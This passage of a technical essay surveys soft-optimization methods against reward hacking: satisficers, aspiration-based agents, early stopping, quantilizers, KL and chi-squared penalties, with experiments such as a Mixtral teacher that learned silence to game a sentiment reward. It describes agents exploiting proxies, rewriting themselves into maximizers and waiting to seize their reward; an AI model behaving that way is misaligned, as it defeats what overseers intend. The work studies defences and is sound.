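Stuart Armstrong, who has written several posts about satisficers on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2015 that their real problem is undefined behaviour. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of only 0.5, and it can press a button that makes one paperclip. Pressing the button is enough, but so is any plan that includes pressing it, such as first sending out another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese. The definition of a satisficer doesn't limit it to the minimum required, though people imagine that it will do only that.

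A satisficer could be given a rule for choosing among the ways to reach its threshold. In the comments on Armstrong's earlier post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), one reader suggested that we usually want the threshold reached quickly. But an agent built to do this maximizes speed, and the fastest route may be an exploit. Minimizing effort has the same weakness, since cheating often takes less effort than doing the job.

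Another reader suggested giving the agent many thresholds. People care about hundreds of things, and a plan that does well enough on most of them is less likely to be terrible for the rest. (Simon also came to think that separate levels were more realistic. A house buyer, for example, might have one each for price, size and location.) Armstrong answered that several thresholds are equivalent to one, because the agent can require its smallest margin over any threshold to be positive. That is true, but the combined test still rejects more plans than any single threshold would. However, it only tests for things the designer thought to include.

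### Turning into a maximizer

Armstrong's 2011 objection concerns agents that can rewrite their own code. Suppose a satisficer has a complicated plan that reaches its threshold. A maximizer of the same score would do at least as well on average, because it would use that plan or a better one. The satisficer could therefore reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer, which might be simpler than carrying out the plan.

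The word "want" in the post's title is too strong for most cases. An agent that already expects to reach its threshold gains nothing by rewriting itself, so the rewrite is acceptable but not preferred. Armstrong replied that the agent might not reach the threshold without the rewrite, and a reader gave an example.

A satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and then 10 if it turns down the 9. A satisficer would accept the 9, so its expected total before the toss is only 8.5. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and take the 10, for an expected total of 9, so the satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer.

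Other readers pointed out that the agent could instead choose a whole strategy before the toss, including a commitment to refuse the 9. It would then not need to rewrite itself, although it would act just as a maximizer would. The example works only because 9 is the best possible average in this game. With a target of 8.5, the satisficer could accept the 9 and stay as it is. The closer a target is to the best possible score, the more the agent has to behave like a maximizer to meet it.

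Readers also raised the danger that, even with a low target, a satisficer might build a maximizer to help reach it. The maximizer could then keep going after the satisficer had stopped.

### Maximizing the chance of success

Some strange gambles can also pass a threshold on the average score. A one-in-a-million chance of 10 million paperclips gives an average of 10, which passes a threshold of 9. One fix is to cap the score at 9 before averaging, which reduces the gamble's average to 9 millionths of a paperclip.

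But an agent that maximizes a capped score is still a maximizer. The same is true if the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the threshold and 0 for missing it, as Simon's division into satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes might suggest. The average reward is then

$$1 \cdot P(\text{score} \ge t) + 0 \cdot P(\text{score} < t) = P(\text{score} \ge t)$$

so the agent maximizes its probability of success.

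Maximizing the probability of reaching a threshold can push an agent towards extreme plans. Suppose the threshold is 9, and an ordinary plan scores 10 on average while an extreme plan scores 15, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Both averages are above the threshold, but the ordinary plan succeeds 84% of the time and the extreme plan fails about once in a billion attempts, so the agent chooses the extreme one. It could also keep adding backups and checks to raise the probability slightly. Armstrong's example is a bounded maximizer that keeps recounting the paperclips it has already made.

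The designer could instead accept any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success. The agent then has no reason to raise that chance to 99.9999%, but it is a satisficer again, with no rule for choosing among the plans that pass.

### Aiming for a target from both sides

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his collaborators are developing agents that aim for a target without trying to exceed it. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) explains that the team doubts anyone can write an objective that is safe to maximize, so their agents receive goals as constraints, called aspirations. The simplest aspiration is an exact average, such as bringing home 2.5 apples per trip. A satisficer with a target of at least 2.5 could buy every apple in the market, but that would violate an exact target.

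*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* sets out the method:

1. The agent uses a model of the world to calculate the lowest and highest average totals that it could still get after each possible action.
2. It gives each action its own aspiration. This is the current aspiration if it lies within that action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
3. It picks one action whose aspiration is no higher than the current one and another whose aspiration is no lower. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that give the right average.
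4. After acting, it sets a new aspiration at the same relative position within the range that is now possible.

In the post's example, an agent can stay at home and get no apples, walk to a market, or take public transport, which reaches the market in time on two trips out of three. At the market, the agent can buy one or two packs of three apples. Walking therefore gives 3 to 6 apples on average, and public transport 2 to 4.

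Suppose the agent considers staying at home and walking, which have aspirations of 0 and 3. It walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack if it does, for an average of 2.5. If it considers public transport instead, 2.5 already lies within that option's range, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If it then reaches the market, it aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, so it buys a second pack with probability 1/4. It reaches the market with probability 2/3, so the average is again 2.5.

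The post proves that the method always hits the target average if the target is possible and the world model is correct. But a correct average is not necessarily safe. In another of the post's examples, an agent tasked with restoring Earth's pre-industrial temperature could get the average right by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Similarly, in the five-output example under proxy A, always producing output c gives an average proxy score of 0.8 and a true reward of 0.9. Producing output e 80% of the time and output a 20% of the time gives the same average proxy score, but an average true reward of only 0.08.

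Safety therefore depends heavily on which actions the agent considers in step 3. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) suggest several criteria for this choice. The agent could favour actions close to a default policy learned from people, or avoid situations in which a malfunction could make the world very unpredictable. They recommend making safer actions more likely, because always taking the one with the best safety score would be another kind of maximizing.

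The method also extends to goals with several measures, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for no more than one euro each. Adding measures makes a goal more specific, but the designer still has to think of the right ones.

An upper limit can reject outputs that score too high, which a minimum threshold can't do. Suppose a designer knows that honest outputs score about 0.85 under proxy B and accepts only outputs that score between 0.8 and 0.87. This range rejects output a, which scores too high, and leaves only output c. A proven limit exposed AlphaEvolve's impossible scores in the same way.

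Learning this behaviour is harder than planning it with a known model. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023), a report on an internship with Heitzig, adapted two standard RL algorithms. The agents did fairly well at repeated choices between a few options but fell short in more complex environments. A maximizer only has to learn which action is best, whereas an agent that aims for a particular total needs accurate estimates of how much each action will yield. These experiments measured how closely agents hit their targets, so they provide no direct evidence about specification gaming. The team has also set aside the question of how to stop an agent from getting someone else to do the maximizing.

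### Robust satisficing

Operations researchers, who study how to make decisions in areas such as planning and logistics, have another way to choose among acceptable options. Robust satisficing picks the option that would still meet the target under the largest errors. (These are errors in the score or the model behind it. A robust solution, by contrast, keeps its score when its own parameters change slightly.)

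If the score of option $a$ could be too high by up to $\varepsilon$ times some scale $s(a)$, the option still meets the target as long as $\hat r(a) - \varepsilon s(a) \ge t$. The largest error it can withstand is therefore

$$\varepsilon^*(a) = \frac{\hat r(a) - t}{s(a)}$$

and the method chooses the option with the largest $\varepsilon^*$. If the designer assumes the same scale for every option, this is simply the option with the highest score. Under proxy A with $t = 0.7$, it would be e, the worst of the three acceptable outputs.

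Robust satisficing helps to the extent that the designer knows which scores to distrust. Suppose that d's score could be wrong by four times as much as c's, and e's by ten times as much, because the model rarely produces d or e. Dividing the margins of c, d and e (0.10, 0.22 and 0.30) by 1, 4 and 10 gives 0.10, 0.055 and 0.03, so the method picks c. Like the penalty on unusual outputs, this assumption would fail under proxy B, where it favours a.

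### Stopping training early

Another way to use the idea is to stop training early rather than limit the trained agent. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop from a geometric explanation of why true reward often rises and then falls.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, $\eta^\pi$. The policy's average reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state, or $J_R(\pi) = \eta^\pi \cdot R$. The points for all policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and the policy that maximizes it is the point furthest in that direction. The angle $\theta$ between the directions of the proxy and the true reward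 measures how much the two rewards disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies in the same order.

Training that climbs the proxy as steeply as possible starts inside the shape and moves straight in the proxy's direction. If $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path hits a side and turns to follow it, still gaining proxy reward but more slowly. Moving in this new direction may lower the true reward. The path turns again at each further side it hits, and proxy reward rises more slowly after each turn, so the risk of losing true reward grows as training continues.

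The designer doesn't know the true reward's direction but may be able to put a limit on $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues prove that no true reward within this angle can fall as long as the proxy reward rises fast enough for the distance travelled. Training should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

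Here $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$ is the rate at which the proxy reward rises when no side blocks the path. So the rule stops optimization when progress becomes too slow, rather than at a particular score.

Suppose that $\theta$ is at most 30 degrees and the proxy reward rises at a rate of 1 while the path is free. Since $\sin 30° = 0.5$, training should stop when the rate falls below 0.5. The table shows a two-dimensional example, where the true reward's direction could be 30 degrees to either side of the proxy's and the path bends to the right.

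| Part of the path | Proxy gain per unit | True gain if the true reward lies to the left | True gain if it lies to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the shape | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Along the first side | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Along the second side | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.74 |

The rule stops training at the corner where the second side begins. This avoids a loss if the true reward lies to the left, but it gives up a large gain if the true reward lies to the right.

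Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in simulated grids, trees and randomly generated environments, using proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. Without early stopping, the true reward peaked and then declined in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every decline, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

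The guarantee also depends on the limit set on the angle $\theta$. If the designer sets the limit too low, the rule can stop too late and allow as much damage as ordinary training. If the limit is too high, the rule is still safe but gives up more reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive but reliable evaluations, such as expert judgements. The frequencies are also hard to calculate in large environments, and estimating them from sample runs can be slow and noisy.

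### When the exploit comes first

Early stopping helps only if true reward rises before it falls. A threshold on the score likewise needs the search to reach an honest solution before an exploit. Suppose that each attempt finds an honest solution that passes the threshold with probability $h$, and an exploit that passes with probability $x$. If the search accepts the first solution that passes, the chance that it is an exploit is

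$$\frac{x}{x + h}$$

If a program-repair system finds a real repair once in 100,000 attempts and an exploit once in 1,000, it will accept an exploit 99% of the time. Lowering the threshold helps only if it increases the number of acceptable real solutions by a larger factor than the number of acceptable exploits.

When the exploit is easy but scores less than the honest solution, the designer needs a higher threshold instead. In the Boat Race puzzle, laps earned 24 points and the back-and-forth trick earned about 22, so a threshold of 23 would have ruled out only the trick. The smaller models would then have failed, but the designer would at least have seen the failure.

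Any threshold that an honest solution meets will also accept an easy exploit that scores at least as much. GenProg's empty list would have passed even if the threshold had been full marks.

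## Quantilization: choosing at random from the best fraction

The definition of a satisficer doesn't specify which acceptable option the agent takes. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), resolved this with the quantilizer, which picks at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her proposal, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. One of her examples is an agent that has to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. A maximizer would consider every trading strategy, including those that crash the market. A quantilizer could start from the strategies that human traders use, rank them by expected profit and pick one at random from the top 10%.

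### The bound and its proof

Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution. Rank the actions by proxy score and work down from the top until their combined base probability reaches $q$. A $q$-quantilizer chooses among these actions in their base proportions:

$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

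If an action straddles the cutoff, only the part of its probability above the cutoff counts. With $q = 1$, the agent imitates the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions that have nonzero probability under the base distribution.

No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. Suppose that each action also has a hidden cost $c(a) \ge 0$, which the proxy ignores. Then

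$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times the expected hidden harm of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If human traders cause a crash once in a million trades, a 0.1-quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000 trades. The designer doesn't have to know what the harms are, as long as they are low on average under the base distribution.

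Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee gets a higher average proxy score. A designer who knows nothing about the costs has to allow for all of them falling on the action whose probability the agent raises by the largest factor. Keeping the worst case to $1/q$ times the base cost therefore means capping every action's probability at $1/q$ times its base probability. Under that cap, an agent gets the best average proxy score by giving each action its maximum probability, starting from the top of the ranking, until the probabilities add up to 1. This is what a quantilizer does. *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that this theorem was the important part of the work, because staying close to a safe policy is already common practice.

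The guarantee depends on the random choice. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that other ways of mixing imitation with optimization can lose it. For example, an agent might take the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human behaviour. If humans take that action once in a million attempts, the agent makes the action, and any hidden harm it causes, a million times as likely.

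The cap also helps with the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer to reach its threshold. If humans almost never hand a job to a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do it either.

### The same bound for best-of-n

Best-of-n can return an action $a$ only if $a$ appears among the $n$ draws, which happens with probability at most $nD(a)$. The proof above then works with $n$ in place of $1/q$, so the expected hidden cost is at most $n$ times the base cost.

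The best of 10 samples therefore has the same cap as a 0.1-quantilizer, but its average choice is worse. That choice ranks above 91% of the base distribution, compared with 95% for the quantilizer, because ten draws sometimes contain nothing good. *Explained simply quantilizers* still recommends best-of-n because it is simpler and almost as good.

A compromise is to draw 100 samples and pick one of the best 10 at random. An action appears $100\,D(a)$ times on average, and each appearance has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being picked, so the action's probability of being chosen is again capped at $10\,D(a)$. On average, the chosen action now ranks above nearly 95% of the base distribution.

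### Rare errors and common errors

In the five-output example from the section on optimization strength, proxy A badly overrates two outputs, d and e, which together make up 4% of the base distribution. An output's hidden cost is the amount by which the proxy overrates it, and the average under the base distribution is only 0.0227. The table shows how a quantilizer does under proxy A. The guaranteed true reward is the proxy score minus the limit on hidden cost.

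| $q$ | Proxy score | Limit on hidden cost | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.300 | 0.023 | 0.278 | 0.3085 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.045 | 0.555 | 0.617 |
| 0.2 | 0.826 | 0.114 | 0.713 | 0.7925 |
| 0.1 | 0.852 | 0.227 | 0.625 | 0.685 |
| 0.04 | 0.930 | 0.568 | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 2.270 | −1.310 | 0.250 |

The best setting is $q = 0.2$, where the true reward exceeds the 0.68 that best-of-n can reach. A larger $q$ includes mediocre outputs, and at 0.04 or below only the overrated outputs remain. Here the guarantee peaks at the same $q$ as the true reward, so a designer who could estimate the base distribution's hidden cost could have found this setting from the guarantee alone.

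Proxy B's one badly overrated output, a, makes up half of the base distribution and has the highest score. A quantilizer with any $q$ up to 0.5 always picks it and gets a true reward of 0, compared with 0.3085 for imitation. Even the best setting, $q = 0.995$, improves on imitation by only 0.001. The bound still holds but is useless, because the average hidden cost is already 0.45 under the base distribution. At $q = 0.2$ the bound is therefore 2.25, which is more than the proxy's largest error.

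A quantilizer therefore protects only against errors that are rare in the base distribution. It would protect against GenProg's exploit, an empty list that passed every sorting test, only if the base distribution rarely produced it.

Another possible design sets the cutoff by score and chooses at random among all actions within, say, 20% of the highest score. This avoids mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only exploits, because an exploit may set the highest score. The design works better if the designer caps the score at a level that ordinary plans can reach. For example, if an agent gets credit for only one paperclip and has wire and tools within reach, many harmless plans tie for the top score.

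### When the hidden reward can be positive

The proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so an action's true reward may be lower than its proxy reward but not higher. Carey dropped this assumption. In his framework, the true reward is the proxy reward plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative, and the demonstrations are adequate if their average hidden reward is at least $-k$. The best strategy is the one with the highest guaranteed true reward, and it depends on the possible range of the hidden reward.

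If the hidden reward can't exceed some limit $c$, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, with a suitable choice of $q$. The average hidden reward is then at least

$$-\frac{k + (1-q)\,c}{q}$$

With $c = 0$ this is Taylor's bound. A positive $c$ makes the bound worse because good actions in the base distribution can mask bad ones. Suppose half of a hospital's nurses double-check every dose, for a hidden reward of 10, and the other half skip the check, for a hidden reward of −10. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look adequate. But if the proxy is the number of patients seen per hour, the top half is all nurses who skip the check. A 0.5-quantilizer then gets a hidden reward of −10, the worst the formula allows.

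If harm has a limit but benefit doesn't, either maximizing or imitating gives the best guarantee. In the worst case, every action a quantilizer takes does the maximum harm, while the actions it discarded would have had large hidden benefits. A maximizer can't do more than the maximum harm either, and it gets a higher proxy score.

If there is no limit to how bad or how good an action can be, only imitating the base distribution guarantees anything. Any departure from that distribution makes some action more likely and another less likely, and the one made more likely could be disastrous while the other could be wonderful.

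### Carey's three games

Carey also tested quantilizers on three standard RL tasks, changing the reward in each so that an agent could game it.

| Game | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the RL agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
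| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To build each quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate that fraction. He compared these networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with an RL agent that maximized the proxy.

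The quantilizers earned more true reward than the RL agents in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with larger fractions were not much better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey claims in his abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but his results fully support this only for the RL baseline.

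The theory doesn't predict this pattern. Video Pinball was the only game with a guarantee, because its hidden reward is never positive. Two practical details may explain the difference. In the Hopper demonstrations, people who leaned further forward also tended to do better, so ranking by the proxy selected good players. In Video Pinball, lowering $q$ didn't reliably raise even the proxy score, which suggests that the networks failed to learn what the best players did. The top 1% of the 380 Video Pinball demonstrations is only about four games, while the top 1% in Hopper is 38.

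The experiments are therefore decent evidence that starting from human behaviour prevents gross exploits, but much weaker evidence for quantilization itself, because imitation prevented them too.

### What the base distribution has to provide

MIRI notes that a quantilizer depends strongly on its base distribution. That distribution has to be safe, because the bound multiplies any hidden harm already in it, and it has to include enough good actions. If a task needs a plan that people would think of once in a billion attempts, $q$ has to be about one in a billion to select it reliably. The bound then guarantees almost nothing, because it allows a billion times the human level of hidden harm.

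The base distribution also needs some variety. If it is a very accurate model of one person, it might predict that person's next action with 99% confidence. A 0.1-quantilizer could then do something else at most 10% of the time, so it would do little more than imitate that person.

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant calls training one an open problem.

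### Quantilizing over many steps

Taylor's bound covers a single choice. If an agent quantilizes separately at every step, the factors can multiply. Suppose a harmful plan needs five unusual steps in a row, and people take each of them once in 100 opportunities. The whole plan then has a base probability of 1 in 10 billion. A 0.1-quantilizer can raise the probability of each step to 1 in 10 and that of the plan to 1 in 100,000, which is 100,000 times the base probability.

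The agent could instead choose a whole plan at once from the top 10% of plans, which keeps the factor at 10 but gains much less. Suppose an agent has 100 unrelated tasks, with scores that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If it quantilizes each task separately with $q = 0.1$, it scores 1.75 above average per task. If it quantilizes over complete plans, it gains only 0.18 per task, because high and low scores mostly cancel out across 100 tasks, even in the top 10% of plans.

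Separate choices are less dangerous when each step causes its own harm, whatever happens at the others. The total cost is then a sum over steps, each at most $1/q$ times its base level, so the total is also at most $1/q$ times the base total. Vanessa Kosoy extended this case in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018). An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions. Kosoy replaced the unknown cost with an unknown penalty that builds up as the agent moves around. The follow-up, *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, treats the problem as a game against an adversary who sets the penalty. The adversary's best move is to put the whole penalty on the state that the agent now visits more often by the largest factor, so the agent maximizes

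$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \eta \,\max_s \frac{\text{how often the agent visits } s}{\text{how often the base policy visits } s}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. This applies the quantilizer's cap to the states that the agent reaches instead of the actions it takes. Kosoy showed that a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, so the problem isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the method needs a known, finite model of the environment, which few real tasks have.

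For deep RL, Benjamin Kolb proposed a different method in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project plan for the 2025 AI Safety Camp. The agent would imitate only those attempts by the base policy that reached a given total reward, which amounts to quantilizing over whole attempts. The simplest version only requires smoothly capping the total reward in an existing algorithm.

Kolb points out that this goes wrong when the environment is random, because high-scoring attempts may have been lucky. Suppose one option always pays 5 and a lottery ticket pays 10 with probability 1 in 10. If the threshold is 8, only winning tickets pass, so the agent learns to buy tickets and earns 1 on average instead of 5. Taylor's definition avoids this by ranking policies by their average results, but that ranking is hard to break down into single steps.

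### Why a KL limit promises less

The KL penalty that developers commonly add in RL resembles quantilizing but limits rare actions less strictly. A $q$-quantilizer's KL divergence from the base model is at most $\log(1/q)$, or 2.3 nats for $q = 0.1$. A policy with the same KL limit could take a one-in-a-million action 20% of the time and otherwise behave like the base model, while a 0.1-quantilizer would take that action with probability at most 1 in 100,000.

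Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, identify a further problem that also affects quantilizers. The base model only imitates the people the designer trusts. Suppose those people never take some harmful action, but the model, because of its uncertainty, gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite divergence from the people. A 0.01-quantilizer built on this model could take the harmful action 10% of the time without exceeding its cap.

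Cohen and colleagues prove that, in theory, more training data barely helps with this. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave and favours simple ones. One hypothesis is that people act normally until some event happens for the first time, and then do whatever maximizes the reward. If the event has never happened, no data can be evidence against this hypothesis. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the hypothesis keeps at least about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. An RL agent can then wait for the event and switch to maximizing. The switch adds only about 14 nats to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, however long the maximizing continues. As data accumulates, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, so switching adds more divergence, but this increase is extraordinarily slow.

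Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They used RL to train one copy to play a teacher in a chat with a student, played by another copy, and rewarded the teacher when the student's replies sounded positive. They designed the teacher's network so that its total KL divergence from the original model over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed budget.

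With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each blank reply received half the maximum reward because it counted as neutral. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more blank replies. With 10 nats, it fell silent less reliably. It used most of its budget in the first few replies. Once the chat had gone quiet, more silence was also likely under the original model, so staying silent used few additional nats.

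A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps ignoring the student, so the policy's behavior had probably moved further from that of real people than from that of the base model. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

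Longer chats with the same total budget did not dilute the problem. Silence was about as common as before with 10 nats and more common with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. A limit on the average divergence per token can therefore be misleading. (These results come from three training runs with the larger budget and three with the smaller, after the researchers discarded a fourth that had learned too little.)

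The experiment confirms only part of the theory. The teacher exploited a simple behaviour that the base model hadn't ruled out, but it didn't wait for a new event and then take control of its own reward. Cohen and colleagues say current systems are too weak to do that.

Their solution is a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. If three models give a harmful action probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.002, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. With high probability, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people would have of taking it, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict relative to the people. The quantilizer's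 cap would hold for the same reason. But nobody knows how to build a practical version, and the agent might ask for help very often at first.

### Correlated proxies and the worst case

A KL limit allows rare actions to become far more likely, and the quantilizer's cap is hard to impose on a neural network. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a penalty that falls between the two. Like the paper's definition of a hackable proxy, the method assumes a correlation $r > 0$ between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. This assumption reasonably describes how designers choose proxies. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, and the correlation fails only when a car does something that drivers almost never do, such as stopping indefinitely on a ramp.

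They prove that for any policy $\pi$ that visits only states and actions that the base policy also visits,

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the policy's gain over the base policy, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. It is the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's actions, minus 1. A policy that raises the probability of a one-in-a-million action to 1% has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

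In the five-output example, proxy A has a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward, and a 0.2-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 4. The theorem guarantees a true reward of at least 0.62, and the actual value is 0.79. Proxy B has a correlation of −0.43, so it does not meet the theorem's assumption. Common errors lower the correlation, which a designer could estimate by checking a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

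Laidlaw and colleagues also measure divergence over the states a policy reaches, as Kosoy did, not just over its actions in each state. In their insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions but pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. To estimate the divergence, they train a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

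They tested this in five environments where ordinary RL exploits the proxy. The first three are simulations that Pan and colleagues also used. The other two are a chat model with a small reward model as its proxy, and a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

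| Environment | Base policy | RL, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | RL on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
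| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, RL performed much worse than the base policy in every environment. The new penalty beat the usual KL penalty in every environment, and in the insulin simulation it recovered most of the possible gain while the KL penalty recovered none. The gains were small in the pandemic simulation and in chat, where penalizing actions and penalizing states are equivalent. However, the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by checking which worked best on the true reward, which a designer usually can't do.

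Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further by training directly against the worst case. For each policy, they find the reward that scores it lowest among all rewards with the assumed correlation, then train the policy to do as well as possible under that reward. The resulting formula resembles the earlier one but gives a tighter bound. They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained the second network too little, so policies still reached states that the base policy never visits.

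In the next table, 0 is the base policy's level, "earlier" is the chi-squared method and "worst-case" is the new one.

| Environment | True reward, earlier | True reward, worst-case | Worst possible reward, earlier | Worst possible reward, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
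| Chat | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The new method improved the worst case in every environment, often by a large amount. This is unsurprising, because Liu and colleagues trained for the worst case and also used it to choose their settings. In traffic, chat and tomatoes, improving the worst case lowered the true reward. Every figure in the last column is still negative, so the new method can't guarantee an improvement on the base policy. The figures also exclude behaviour in states that the base policy never visits, where the worst case has no limit.

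The guarantee improves if the designer knows more about the true reward. Liu and colleagues trained a second version assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's features, with unknown weights. Its worst case was slightly better than the base policy, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation. But the traffic proxy leaves out commuting time and the pandemic proxy leaves out political cost, both of which matter. When the researchers allowed for these missing features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

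## Optimizers that prefer robust solutions

An optimizer can search hard for the highest score and still pass over some exploits if it scores each candidate together with its neighbours. Evolution strategies (ES) do this by averaging the scores of many randomly altered copies of a model. If an exploit works only at very precise parameter settings, most of the copies around it fail and the average score is low. The safety case for ES therefore depends on intended solutions being robust to small parameter changes and exploits being fragile.

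### Climbing a blurred score

Ordinary gradient ascent climbs the score $R(\theta)$ of a single set of parameters. ES climbs the average score of the cloud around it:

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right] \qquad\qquad \nabla J_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right]$$

As before, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its scale. The formula for the slope contains only scores and noise, so the update rule from the first section can estimate it from $N$ scored copies. In that rule, Qiu and colleagues normalize each copy's score $R_n$ to

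$$Z_n = \frac{R_n - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Each copy moves the parameters towards its own noise if it scores above the average, and away from that noise if it scores below.

Averaging over the cloud blurs the score in the way that an unfocused lens blurs a picture. Suppose there is only one parameter, and each solution is a bell-shaped peak of height $h$ and width $w$, so that the score at a distance $x$ from its centre is $h e^{-x^2/2w^2}$. After blurring, the height at the centre is

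$$\frac{hw}{\sqrt{w^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

The table applies this to three peaks that are too far apart to affect each other.

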